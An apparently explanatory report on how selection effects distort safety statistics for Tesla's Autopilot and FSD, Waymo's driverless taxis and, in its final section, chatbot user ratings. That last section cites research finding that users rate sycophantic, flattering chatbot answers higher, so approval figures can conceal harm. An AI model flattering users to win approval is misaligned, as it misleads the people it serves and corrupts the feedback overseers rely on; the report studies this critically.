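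As an illustration, the next table shows the same calculation with three values of the ratio. The first two come from the camera study, and the third, 2.97, comes from Tesla's much later figures.

| Assumed ratio, other roads to motorways | Autopilot, first quarter 2021 | Manual, first quarter 2021 | Autopilot's crash rate that quarter | Average over all 11 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22.3 | 48.7 | 54% lower | 47% lower |
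| 2.01 | 38.6 | 49.4 | 22% lower | 10% lower |
| 2.97 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 2% higher | 19% higher |

The same crash reports can show that Autopilot halves crashes or that it slightly increases them. The average advantage disappears once the ratio reaches about 2.3, not far above the value Goodall used.

Of the three ratios, 0.90 has the weakest support, even though it nominally matches Tesla's definition. The camera study covered only about 35 million miles after weighting for age. At its published rates, that means about nine airbag crashes, roughly three of them on motorways. With so few crashes, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5.

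Much larger datasets also contradict it. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) used a year of police-reported crashes from five urban areas in four American states. The researchers work for Waymo, but their data are public. In every area and at every level of severity, including airbag crashes, cars crashed more often on surface streets than on motorways. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate on surface streets was 1.7 to 2.8 times the rate on motorways. At a ratio of 1.7, Autopilot's crash rate would average 19% lower than that of manual driving, and at 2.8 it would average 14% higher.

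The ratio of surface-street to motorway crash rates doesn't simply fall as crashes get more severe. In the United States in 2023, there were 2.7 times as many deaths per mile on surface streets as on motorways, because surface streets have pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic. Among the five urban areas, the ratio for fatal crashes ranged from 1.2 to 5.3. Working out whether Autopilot saves lives would therefore require a ratio for deaths, since the ratio for airbag deployments may differ.

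Koopman's figure of 2.97 comes from the "US average" that Tesla published in November 2025, in which cars went 1.5 million miles between major collisions on motorways and 505,000 on other roads. Tesla splits the national rate by road type using data from its own manually driven cars, so the ratio describes Teslas. This makes it more relevant here, as does counting crashes by whether airbags or other restraints deployed. But the figure dates from more than four years after Goodall's last quarter, and Tesla's description of what counts as a motorway is vague. By 2025 drivers were also using the software for many of their easier motorway miles. If the motorway miles they still drove by hand were harder than average, the true ratio would be higher than 2.97.

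The better evidence therefore indicates a ratio for airbag crashes closer to two or three than to one. Road type probably explains most of Autopilot's advantage in these years and could explain all of it.

### Easier miles on the same road

Even a perfect adjustment for road type would treat all motorway miles as equally risky. LeBlanc and colleagues, from GM and the University of Michigan, compared manual and assisted miles on motorways in more than 2,600 Cadillacs equipped with Super Cruise. Their results are odds ratios, in which 1 would mean that the condition made no difference to whether drivers used the system:

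| Motorway condition | Odds ratio, Super Cruise against manual |
|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 6.87 |
| Outside fully urban areas | 1.96 |
| Straighter road | 1.47 |
| Night | 1.45 |
| No rain | 1.35 |

Traffic has by far the largest effect. If half of manual motorway miles were in free-flowing traffic, an odds ratio of 6.87 would mean that 87% of Super Cruise miles were. Most of these preferences make the system look safer, because drivers use it more in dry weather and on straight roads. Their preference for using it at night makes it look less safe, because driving is more dangerous in the dark.

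Tesla drivers may respond to traffic differently. For *Travel Behavior Changes Among Users of Partially Automated Vehicles*, Hardman (2020) interviewed 36 Autopilot users in northern California, who found the system especially helpful in stop-and-go traffic and became more willing to drive in it. We therefore can't assume the Cadillac odds apply to Teslas, and for some drivers congestion may make Autopilot look worse.

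Selection also happens within a single trip. Goodall cites *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) for the finding that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a motorway, both of which raise the risk of a crash. The car itself initiated only 0.5% of nearly 20,000 Autopilot disengagements in an MIT study, according to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site. In interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and the FSD beta, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*) found that drivers also switch the system off when they expect it to fail. Tesla's five-second window doesn't correct for this selection when a driver takes control half a mile before an exit, because the whole manoeuvre is then recorded as manual driving.

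The GM study compared more than 9,000 drives over the same stretches of road by the same vehicle, at similar times and in similar traffic. The odds of braking harder than 2.6 metres per second squared were 42% lower with Super Cruise on (95% interval 24% to 56%). This is better evidence for driver assistance than a raw crash rate, because easier roads and lighter traffic can't explain the difference. However, the analysis left out braking after the system disengaged, so if a driver saw trouble, took over and then braked hard, that braking would not count against Super Cruise. Hard braking is also only a stand-in for crashes.

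Crashes were too rare to answer the question. The Cadillacs covered 1.7 million miles on Super Cruise without triggering an automatic crash notification. At the motorway airbag rates in the camera study and in Scanlon and colleagues' five areas, human drivers would be expected to have 0.5 to 2 crashes over that distance, so having none is unremarkable.

Roads grouped as "motorway" can also differ widely in risk. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the state's toll motorway. Goodall's 55 mph threshold would put some roads of both kinds in the same group. If Autopilot's miles in that group were mostly on the safer kind and the manual miles were not, his adjustment removed too little of the effect of road type.

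He also had no data on weather or glare. Some systems can't work in rain or snow, so the driver handles those miles. FSD reportedly tends to switch off when the sun is low, which would leave miles with glare to the driver too. Correcting for either would probably shrink Autopilot's advantage further.

### Who the drivers are

The best early portrait of Autopilot's users comes from a survey that Hardman, Lee and Tal (2019), in *Partially automated vehicles and travel behavior*, ran in March and April 2018. Their 3,002 respondents in 36 states included 424 owners of Teslas with Autopilot. Goodall used the survey to compare the ages of Tesla owners with those of all licensed drivers, and combined this with crash rates by age from the camera study:

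| Age | Tesla owners | Licensed drivers | Severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 0.7% | 12% | 1,413 |
| 25–39 | 12.1% | 26% | 531 |
| 40–54 | 29.3% | 28% | 501 |
| 55–74 | 47.5% | 27% | 604 |
| 75 and over | 10.3% | 7% | 1,059 |

Tesla had almost no owners under 25, the group with the highest crash rate. Weighting the crash rates in the last column by the ages of Tesla's owners gives 617 crashes per 100 million miles, and weighting them by the ages of licensed drivers gives 685, or 11% more. Goodall's age adjustment therefore raises Tesla's reported rates by about 11% to estimate what they would be if its drivers had the same age distribution as licensed drivers nationally.

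Goodall had one set of ages for all Tesla owners, so his age adjustment raised the Autopilot and manual crash rates by the same proportion and left the 10% difference between them unchanged. Age helps explain why Teslas crash less than other cars. To learn whether it also explains why Teslas crash less on Autopilot than under manual driving, he would have needed drivers' ages for the Autopilot and manual miles separately.

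The survey suggests, though weakly, that age has little to do with how much owners use Autopilot. The published version, *How do drivers use automation?* (2019), sorts the owners into four groups, from people who used Autopilot on most kinds of road to people who used it rarely and only on clear, empty motorways. Age did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.27), but mileage did. The two groups that used Autopilot most drove nearly 15,000 miles a year, compared with roughly 9,000 to 10,500 for the other two. People who drive that much have more practice and probably do more of their driving on motorways, so some of them would have low crash rates per mile even without Autopilot.

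Income and education also remain unadjusted. Goodall notes that well-educated, middle-aged people are more likely to buy luxury cars and less likely to crash. Koopman adds that FSD buyers may live in richer areas with better roads. Like age, these traits mostly affect comparisons with the rest of the country. They affect the comparison between Teslas driven with and without assistance only if richer or more careful owners drive a larger share of the assisted miles than of the unassisted ones. The owners Hardman interviewed had not bought their cars for Autopilot and did not know its benefits until they used it, so bias from people choosing a Tesla for Autopilot looks weak, at least among them.

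Alertness is harder to classify, because it can affect whether drivers use the system or be affected by it. Hardman's interviewees valued Autopilot on long, tiring trips. If drivers switch it on when they are tired, its crash rate partly reflects their tiredness, and an analyst should adjust for that. But the system may also make drivers less attentive. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and all three groups reported doing other things more often with the system on. In the GM study, Super Cruise locked the driver out at least once in 32% of the cars that used it, because the driver had ignored repeated warnings to watch the road. If the system causes this inattention, any resulting crashes are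 part of its effect on safety, and adjusting for attention would wrongly remove them.

### What changed with Full Self-Driving

All of Goodall's data come from before drivers commonly used Tesla's software on city streets. At the time, Tesla had released that ability only to selected users, as a beta version of FSD. His 10% therefore applies to Autopilot as people used it between 2018 and early 2021 and can't be used as an estimate for FSD.

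Tesla also selected drivers for the beta in a way it had not for Autopilot. According to an InsideEVs article cited in Goodall's later note, Tesla admitted drivers partly by their Safety Score, its rating of how carefully they drove, until November 2022, when it opened the beta to any driver regardless of score. Such a screen selects people for safe driving, which the crash rate is supposed to measure. If the drivers who passed would have crashed 20% less than other owners even without the beta, software with no effect on safety would appear to prevent a fifth of crashes. The screen's true effect may have been smaller, since people can drive gently while being scored and then relax. Driving on city streets, however, would have raised the beta's crash rate.

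Tesla's newer figures for motorways alone largely remove the difference in road type, the biggest problem Goodall had to correct for using estimates. But FSD's 1.8-fold lead over manually driven Teslas on motorways is not adjusted for anything else. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls such figures useful early signals but says firm conclusions still require adjustment for exposure, vehicle capabilities and driver populations.

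An invented example shows roughly how much the remaining differences could matter. Suppose that 30% of manual motorway miles are in heavy traffic, that FSD's drivers avoid using it there as strongly as Super Cruise's did, and that FSD has no effect on safety. About 6% of FSD's miles would then be in heavy traffic. If crashes were twice as common per mile in heavy traffic, manually driven cars would crash 1.2 times as often as cars on FSD. Crashes would have to be five times as common there for traffic alone to explain the full 1.8-fold gap. That seems unlikely for collisions hard enough to fire an airbag, because heavy traffic is slow. But people also drive manually for exits and lane changes and in rain and glare, and each of these would add something to the gap.

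## Do driverless taxi fleets avoid these selection effects?

Driverless taxis avoid the selection effect behind much of Autopilot's apparent safety advantage, because nobody in the car can switch the system off when the driving gets difficult. Other selection effects remain, because the company chooses the cities and streets, passengers choose the hours and destinations, and the cars drive many of their miles empty. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and researchers have adjusted for some of these effects in its record. Matching human drivers to Waymo's streets and hours increases its advantage over them. Adjusting for empty cars reduces its advantage in injury crashes, but most of that advantage remains.

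### What the company and its passengers choose

Waymo's cars stay off the road in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, according to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024). People still drive and crash in such weather, so its absence from Waymo's record makes the company's cars look safer by comparison. The effect is probably small for now, because such weather is rare in Waymo's main cities.

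The choice of company matters more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with human Uber drivers there. Uber's drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 14.1. Cars from Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 58.6 in their pilot phase and 63.9 afterward. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

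The comparison covered only about a million of Waymo's miles, too few to tell whether 14.1 and 15.5 really differ. Uber's drivers also probably left out many minor crashes, as Scanlon and colleagues point out. But that can't explain a fourfold gap between two driverless fleets. Removing the driver does not by itself make a fleet safe. The record people now cite comes from a company that stayed in business and chose to publish its mileage.

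### Matching the streets

Taxi passengers mostly want to go to busy places, so a county-wide human crash rate would compare Waymo's city-centre miles with a great deal of quiet suburban driving. Chen and colleagues, all of them Waymo employees, correct for this with what they call a dynamic benchmark. They divide each county into map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and use police reports from 2022 and official traffic estimates to calculate the human crash rate in each cell. They count only passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except motorways. Then they average the rates, giving each cell a weight equal to Waymo's mileage there. If *λₛ* is the human crash rate in cell *s* and *mₛ* is Waymo's mileage in that cell, then

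dynamic benchmark = Σ(*mₛ* × *λₛ*) ÷ Σ*mₛ*.

This is standardisation, with Waymo's mix of places as the common mix. An invented county with two cells shows the effect:

| Cell | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of taxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 8 | 20% | 60% |
| Suburb | 2 | 80% | 40% |

The ordinary human average for the county is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 crashes per million miles. The dynamic benchmark is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. A taxi fleet with 2.8 crashes per million miles would look 12.5% safer than the county average and 50% safer than the dynamic benchmark. If the fleet had driven only in the suburb, it would still look 12.5% safer than the county average, even though it crashed 40% more often than human drivers in the suburb.

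Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. The next table shows the factor by which the method raised the human benchmark. Maricopa County contains Phoenix.

| Crashes counted | San Francisco | Maricopa | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
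| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

Adjusting the human crash benchmark for the mix of streets Waymo drives on raised it by 10–47% in San Francisco and 12–20% in Maricopa County. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise, and for the two most severe crash categories it was indistinguishable from zero. The unadjusted comparison therefore made Waymo look worse relative to human drivers almost everywhere. If Waymo's police-reported crash rate in San Francisco were half the county average, it would be 64% below the rate for people driving on the same mix of streets.

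At first the bias ran the other way, because Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a south-western district where people crash less than average. The multiplier was below 1 then, and rose past 1 as the service spread to the busier north-east. In Arizona the multiplier was 1.01 for the original fleet, which drove only in the suburb of Chandler, and 1.14 for the later one. A developer that starts on easier streets will look better than it should when compared with a city-wide average.

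A cell of more than a square kilometre still mixes main roads with side streets, and the official traffic data for small roads are partly modelled estimates. Coarse cells tend to move the benchmark towards the plain average, so the true correction may be larger. Waymo has published its mileage and the human crash counts for each cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### Matching the hours

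Taxis also do more of their driving at night than other cars do. In San Francisco, 40.5% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of all driving in the city in 2016, the only year for which Chen and colleagues had the necessary data. Matching on time of day alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag crashes.

Better traffic data later let Waymo's researchers match both place and time. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined 2023 crash records with hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company. On weekends between midnight and 4 a.m., people crashed 2.67 to 6.23 times as often per mile as they did on average. The hours after midnight account for only 1.5% of human mileage but about four times that share of Waymo's, according to the company's *Not All Miles are Equal*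 (2026).

People who drove where and when Waymo did would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate, depending on the type of crash. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury over 127 million miles. By this estimate, it avoided 359 injury crashes, more than half of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

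Some of that extra night-time risk comes from drunk and exhausted drivers rather than darkness, and matching on the hour puts more of these drivers into the benchmark. That is reasonable for estimating whether replacing today's night traffic with Waymo's cars would prevent crashes, but it overstates the safety benefit for a passenger who would otherwise have ridden with a sober Uber driver.

Goodall estimates that a sober, rested and attentive driver crashes two-thirds as often as the average driver. Compared with such drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 73%. The right correction for night driving is probably larger, because Goodall's ratio covers all hours. But to cancel Waymo's advantage, sober drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver at the same place and hour. Waymo says it compares itself with all drivers because it wants to measure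 its effect on the status quo, and because no public source gives crashes and mileage for sober drivers or taxi drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Waymo employees made all of those adjustments. The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with every crash report that operators of driverless or test vehicles had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped about a quarter of these because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or the incident didn't count as a crash. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

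Companies had to report even scrapes, whereas people often don't report quite serious crashes. So the three researchers read the incident descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and the company name on its door. At least two had to agree, and if no two did, all three discussed the case. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

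Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 64 of them with no driver aboard. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, based on police reports and official mileage, excluding motorways. Waymo's driverless cars therefore had 68% fewer crashes per mile (ratio 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40).

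| Urban area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure means very little. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over that distance, and Waymo had two.

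The overall human rate of 4.06 weights each city by how much people drive there, not by how much Waymo does. Los Angeles supplies 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, supplies 12% and 32%. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage instead gives

(28.2 × 4.63 + 16.0 × 2.40 + 5.2 × 4.01 + 0.6 × 3.48) ÷ 50.0 ≈ 3.84.

At that rate, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes where Waymo had 64, so the reduction is 67% instead of 68%. Weighting by year as well as city makes it 69%. The mix of cities has little effect because Los Angeles, which has the biggest mismatch in share of miles, has a human crash rate almost the same as the overall one. Waymo's larger share of miles in San Francisco lowers the benchmark, and its larger share in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, offsets a little of that.

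Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is probably larger than 35%. Its cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County, but the human figures cover a wider area that includes Oakland. Chen and colleagues put the human rate in the county alone at 5.86 police-reported crashes per million miles, more than twice the 2.40 in the table. Their figure covers only passenger vehicles in 2022, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Waymo's rate would be 73% lower than this county rate.

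### How much rests on the coders' judgement

The interval of 0.25 to 0.40 accounts only for chance variation. The researchers' reading of the incident descriptions could matter more, since they counted only 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in the sample. Waymo's rate would be 83% above the human rate if all 372 were counted, and 88% below it if only the 25 clear cases were. The true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 (45%) of the other 308 incidents.

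Errors on that scale look unlikely. The federal reports mention police involvement for 16% of the incidents the researchers rejected, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the clear cases. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of its incidents involved the police, and a rate based on those alone would be 59% below the human rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, used a language model to classify the descriptions under written rules. The model classified 26.8% of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. A similar increase for Waymo would still leave its rate about 61% below the human rate. But the operators write the descriptions, so if they leave out an injury or damage, a person and a language model could both miss it.

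Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The researchers agree, and say their own method will become unsustainable as fleets grow. This is a good reason to improve the federal register, but the checks above suggest that the sorting did not create Waymo's advantage.

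Differences in speed limits are harder to dismiss. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of the human ones, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes. A fifth of the human crashes happened on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. The study could not adjust for this because nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups. The direction of the bias is also unclear, because slow city streets have more junctions and parked cars, which cause minor crashes, while collisions on fast roads are more likely to injure someone.

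### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger or a charger has nobody in it who can be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study's driverless crashes, 31 (48%) were empty. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo car had passengers. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% below the human rate, partly because some of its cars were empty.

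By a rough calculation, Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 74% if crashes without passengers had caused injuries as often as crashes with them. Of the 33 crashes with passengers aboard, 15 caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with six of the 31 without. At the occupied cars' rate, all 64 crashes would have produced about 29 such cases instead of 21. Raising Waymo's 14 confirmed injury crashes in the same proportion gives about 19.

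*Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers all operators and finds that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Somebody was injured in 65.6% of its comparison crashes with human drivers and 28.1% of driverless crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 43.8% and narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They don't account for 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, which comes mostly from having fewer crashes. Restricting the data to occupied cars also introduces selection, because paid trips may follow different routes at different hours and speeds.

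Airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is Waymo's best reply to the concern that its injury rate is lower because some of its cars are empty. Correcting for empty cars is necessary to judge how well the software drives, but not to count how many people get hurt per vehicle mile, where an empty car that crashes without injuring anyone is a real benefit.

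### Newer cars and insurance claims

The age of the average American car weakened Tesla's comparison, and it could weaken Waymo's too, because Waymo's cars are also new. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using insurance claims to compare 25.3 million driverless miles with two human benchmarks, one for all insured cars and one for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study.

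Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newer human-driven cars (Waymo, 2024). These figures imply that people driving the newer cars had only about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

These percentages are based on only nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, according to Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Drivers of newer cars would have had about 20 injury claims. Because a count as small as two can vary a lot by chance, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from 64% to 99%.

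Liability claims also cover only some crashes. They arise when others seek payment from the vehicle's insurer, so they usually leave out crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind. This makes them suitable for measuring the harm Waymo is responsible for, but they would not show whether its cars tend to stop in ways that lead other people to crash. The empty-car problem affects claims less, since human drivers can't normally claim for their own injuries on their own liability insurance.

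### The latest figures and how far they reach

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer airbag crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance, that difference is enough to rule out a true reduction much below 85%.

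| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Differences in Waymo's advantage between cities therefore come largely from the benchmark, and an error in it would matter a good deal. But even if people everywhere crashed as rarely as they do in Phoenix, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be 66% lower than theirs. The benchmark also includes a correction for human injury crashes not reported to police, assumed to be 32% of the total. Without that correction, the overall reduction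 against the cities' own benchmarks would be about 74%.

The pattern by type of crash is further evidence that Waymo's advantage is real. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions over 56.7 million miles, and the latest data show the same reduction. The reduction for rear-end crashes is only 48%, as expected, since the other driver is usually the one who fails to stop. If the whole benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the rear-end advantage would disappear, but Waymo would still have about 92% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

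Some accounts overstate what the data show. Quartz (2026) described an earlier update as a comparison with people "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe", but the benchmark matches map cells, not routes, and the regular updates don't match time of day. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, but 841 is its central estimate of the number of injury crashes avoided, and the true number could be lower.

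Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable one. At the rate in the IIHS study's four urban areas, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

Another objection is that cheap, convenient taxis could increase traffic enough that total crashes rise even as the crash rate falls. Waymo replies that it would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% for that to happen, but this is the wrong threshold. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the injury crashes of a human mile, Waymo could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a trip that would otherwise have been made by train replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk to the roads. The net effect depends on how people would have travelled without Waymo, which crash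 rates don't measure.

The record also leaves out the places where Waymo has least experience. The mileages in the table add up to the full 271.3 million, so none of those miles come from Houston or Dallas, where Waymo began carrying passengers in February 2026. The results also exclude motorways, where Waymo's mileage is still limited. Waymo also reports that human drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. A reduction measured in Phoenix may therefore not carry over to either city.

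Jang treats this as an insurance pricing problem and estimates how much weight each city's own record should get in setting its price, with the rest going to the average across cities. For the four cities with the most data, the city's own record got between 12% and 46% of the weight. A new city has no record of its own, and every software release changes the driver that the insurer is covering.

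## What do early chatbot users' ratings fail to show?

Harm from a chatbot usually leaves no record that outsiders can count, as a driverless taxi's crashes do, so a developer may instead cite user ratings, most simply the share of rated answers that got a thumbs-up. That share leaves out people who gave up on the product and the great majority of conversations, which nobody rates. It also counts a harmful answer as a success if the user liked it. Developers can use ratings to find failures quickly, but ratings are poor evidence that failures are rare.

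### From use to rating

The first users of a chatbot can differ from those who arrive a few months later. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Between April and September, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The roughly 12,000 users whose full histories they followed barely changed their habits, so most of the shift came from newcomers. In several respects, these newcomers behaved more like heavy users than the earlier adopters had, so early adopters are not always expert users.

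The people who stay are also unusual. From early on, those who became heavy users of Copilot wrote more complex messages and brought more work-related tasks. They seemed to complete more of their tasks too, although human judges often disagreed about what counted as complete. Heavy users have more conversations to rate, so they will probably supply more of the ratings.

Some people stop using a chatbot because they are unhappy with it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed 372 software developers' use of a coding assistant inside Google. Developers who stopped using it had tended to write more negative messages beforehand, though the correlation was weak (0.15). Researchers can add to this selection by dropping occasional users. Nam and colleagues left out anyone who made ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, about half of all users. *How Early Adopters Used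 Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) included only people with at least five interactions, to focus on those who found the chatbot valuable.

Very few of the remaining conversations get a rating. The Google developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and about 2% of conversations. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times. Some may have wanted a second version, but many were probably dissatisfied and never said so. These users had all volunteered to share their conversations, so they may have been keener than most.

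### How the approval share can rise while harm stays the same

In this invented example, users harmed by a chatbot rate their conversations less often than users it helped. The chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, and each one either helps or harms the user. Users who rate always give a thumbs-up if they were helped and a thumbs-down if they were harmed.

| Case | Harmful conversations | Share of helpful ones rated | Share of harmful ones rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
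|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2% | 2% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| B | 2,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 160 | 10 | 94% |
| C | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| D | 2,000 | 2% | 8% | 160 | 160 | 50% |

In case B, most harmed users close the window instead of rating, and approval rises from 80% to 94% with no change in harm. In case C, harm doubles, but approval is still higher than in case A. In case D, harmed users are angry and rate four times as often as the others, so the chatbot looks much worse than it is.

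If *q* is the share of conversations that help, *g* the share of helpful conversations that users rate and *b* the share of harmful ones that they rate, then

approval = *qg* ÷ (*qg* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

The developer sees only how many ratings came in and how many were positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that this gives two equations for three unknowns. The 160 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down in case B could equally have come from a chatbot with only 588 harmful conversations, if users rated 1.7% of harmful and harmless conversations alike. Collecting more ratings would not show which chatbot the developer has.

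Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, think the bias usually makes a developer's system look worse than it is, because people are more likely to give feedback when something breaks. They cite a deployed system with 34% approval whose true quality was 83%, a figure from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. By the formula above, dissatisfied users of that system would have had to rate it more than nine times as often as satisfied ones.

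Their solution is to assume that dissatisfied users rate roughly two and a half times as often as satisfied ones, with a wide margin around that figure. In tests on simulated feedback, the resulting estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the raw approval share. But the simulated users also tended to rate more when dissatisfied, as the method assumes. In case B, where harmed users rate less, the central assumption would raise the estimate from 94% to about 98%, further from the true 80%. The method therefore needs a sample of conversations independently judged for quality, at least to check the direction of the bias.

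The table also assumes that harmed users know they were harmed. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong. Users may also like an answer because it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers, which affirm whatever the user already believes, about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. If harmed users give a thumbs-up, even a rating from every user would not reveal the harm.

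### Bing's first week

Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, at first only for what it called a "select set of people" in over 169 countries. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% "of you" had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. A week later, when more than a million people had come off the waiting list, *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) repeated the figure as "71% of testers".

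Neither post gave the number of ratings. Taken literally, "71% of testers" means that at least 71% of the people with access clicked the button, which is hard to believe given how rarely people rate elsewhere. The figure is more likely a percentage of the testers who rated something, or of the ratings themselves. Those two percentages can differ if a few enthusiasts submit many of the ratings.

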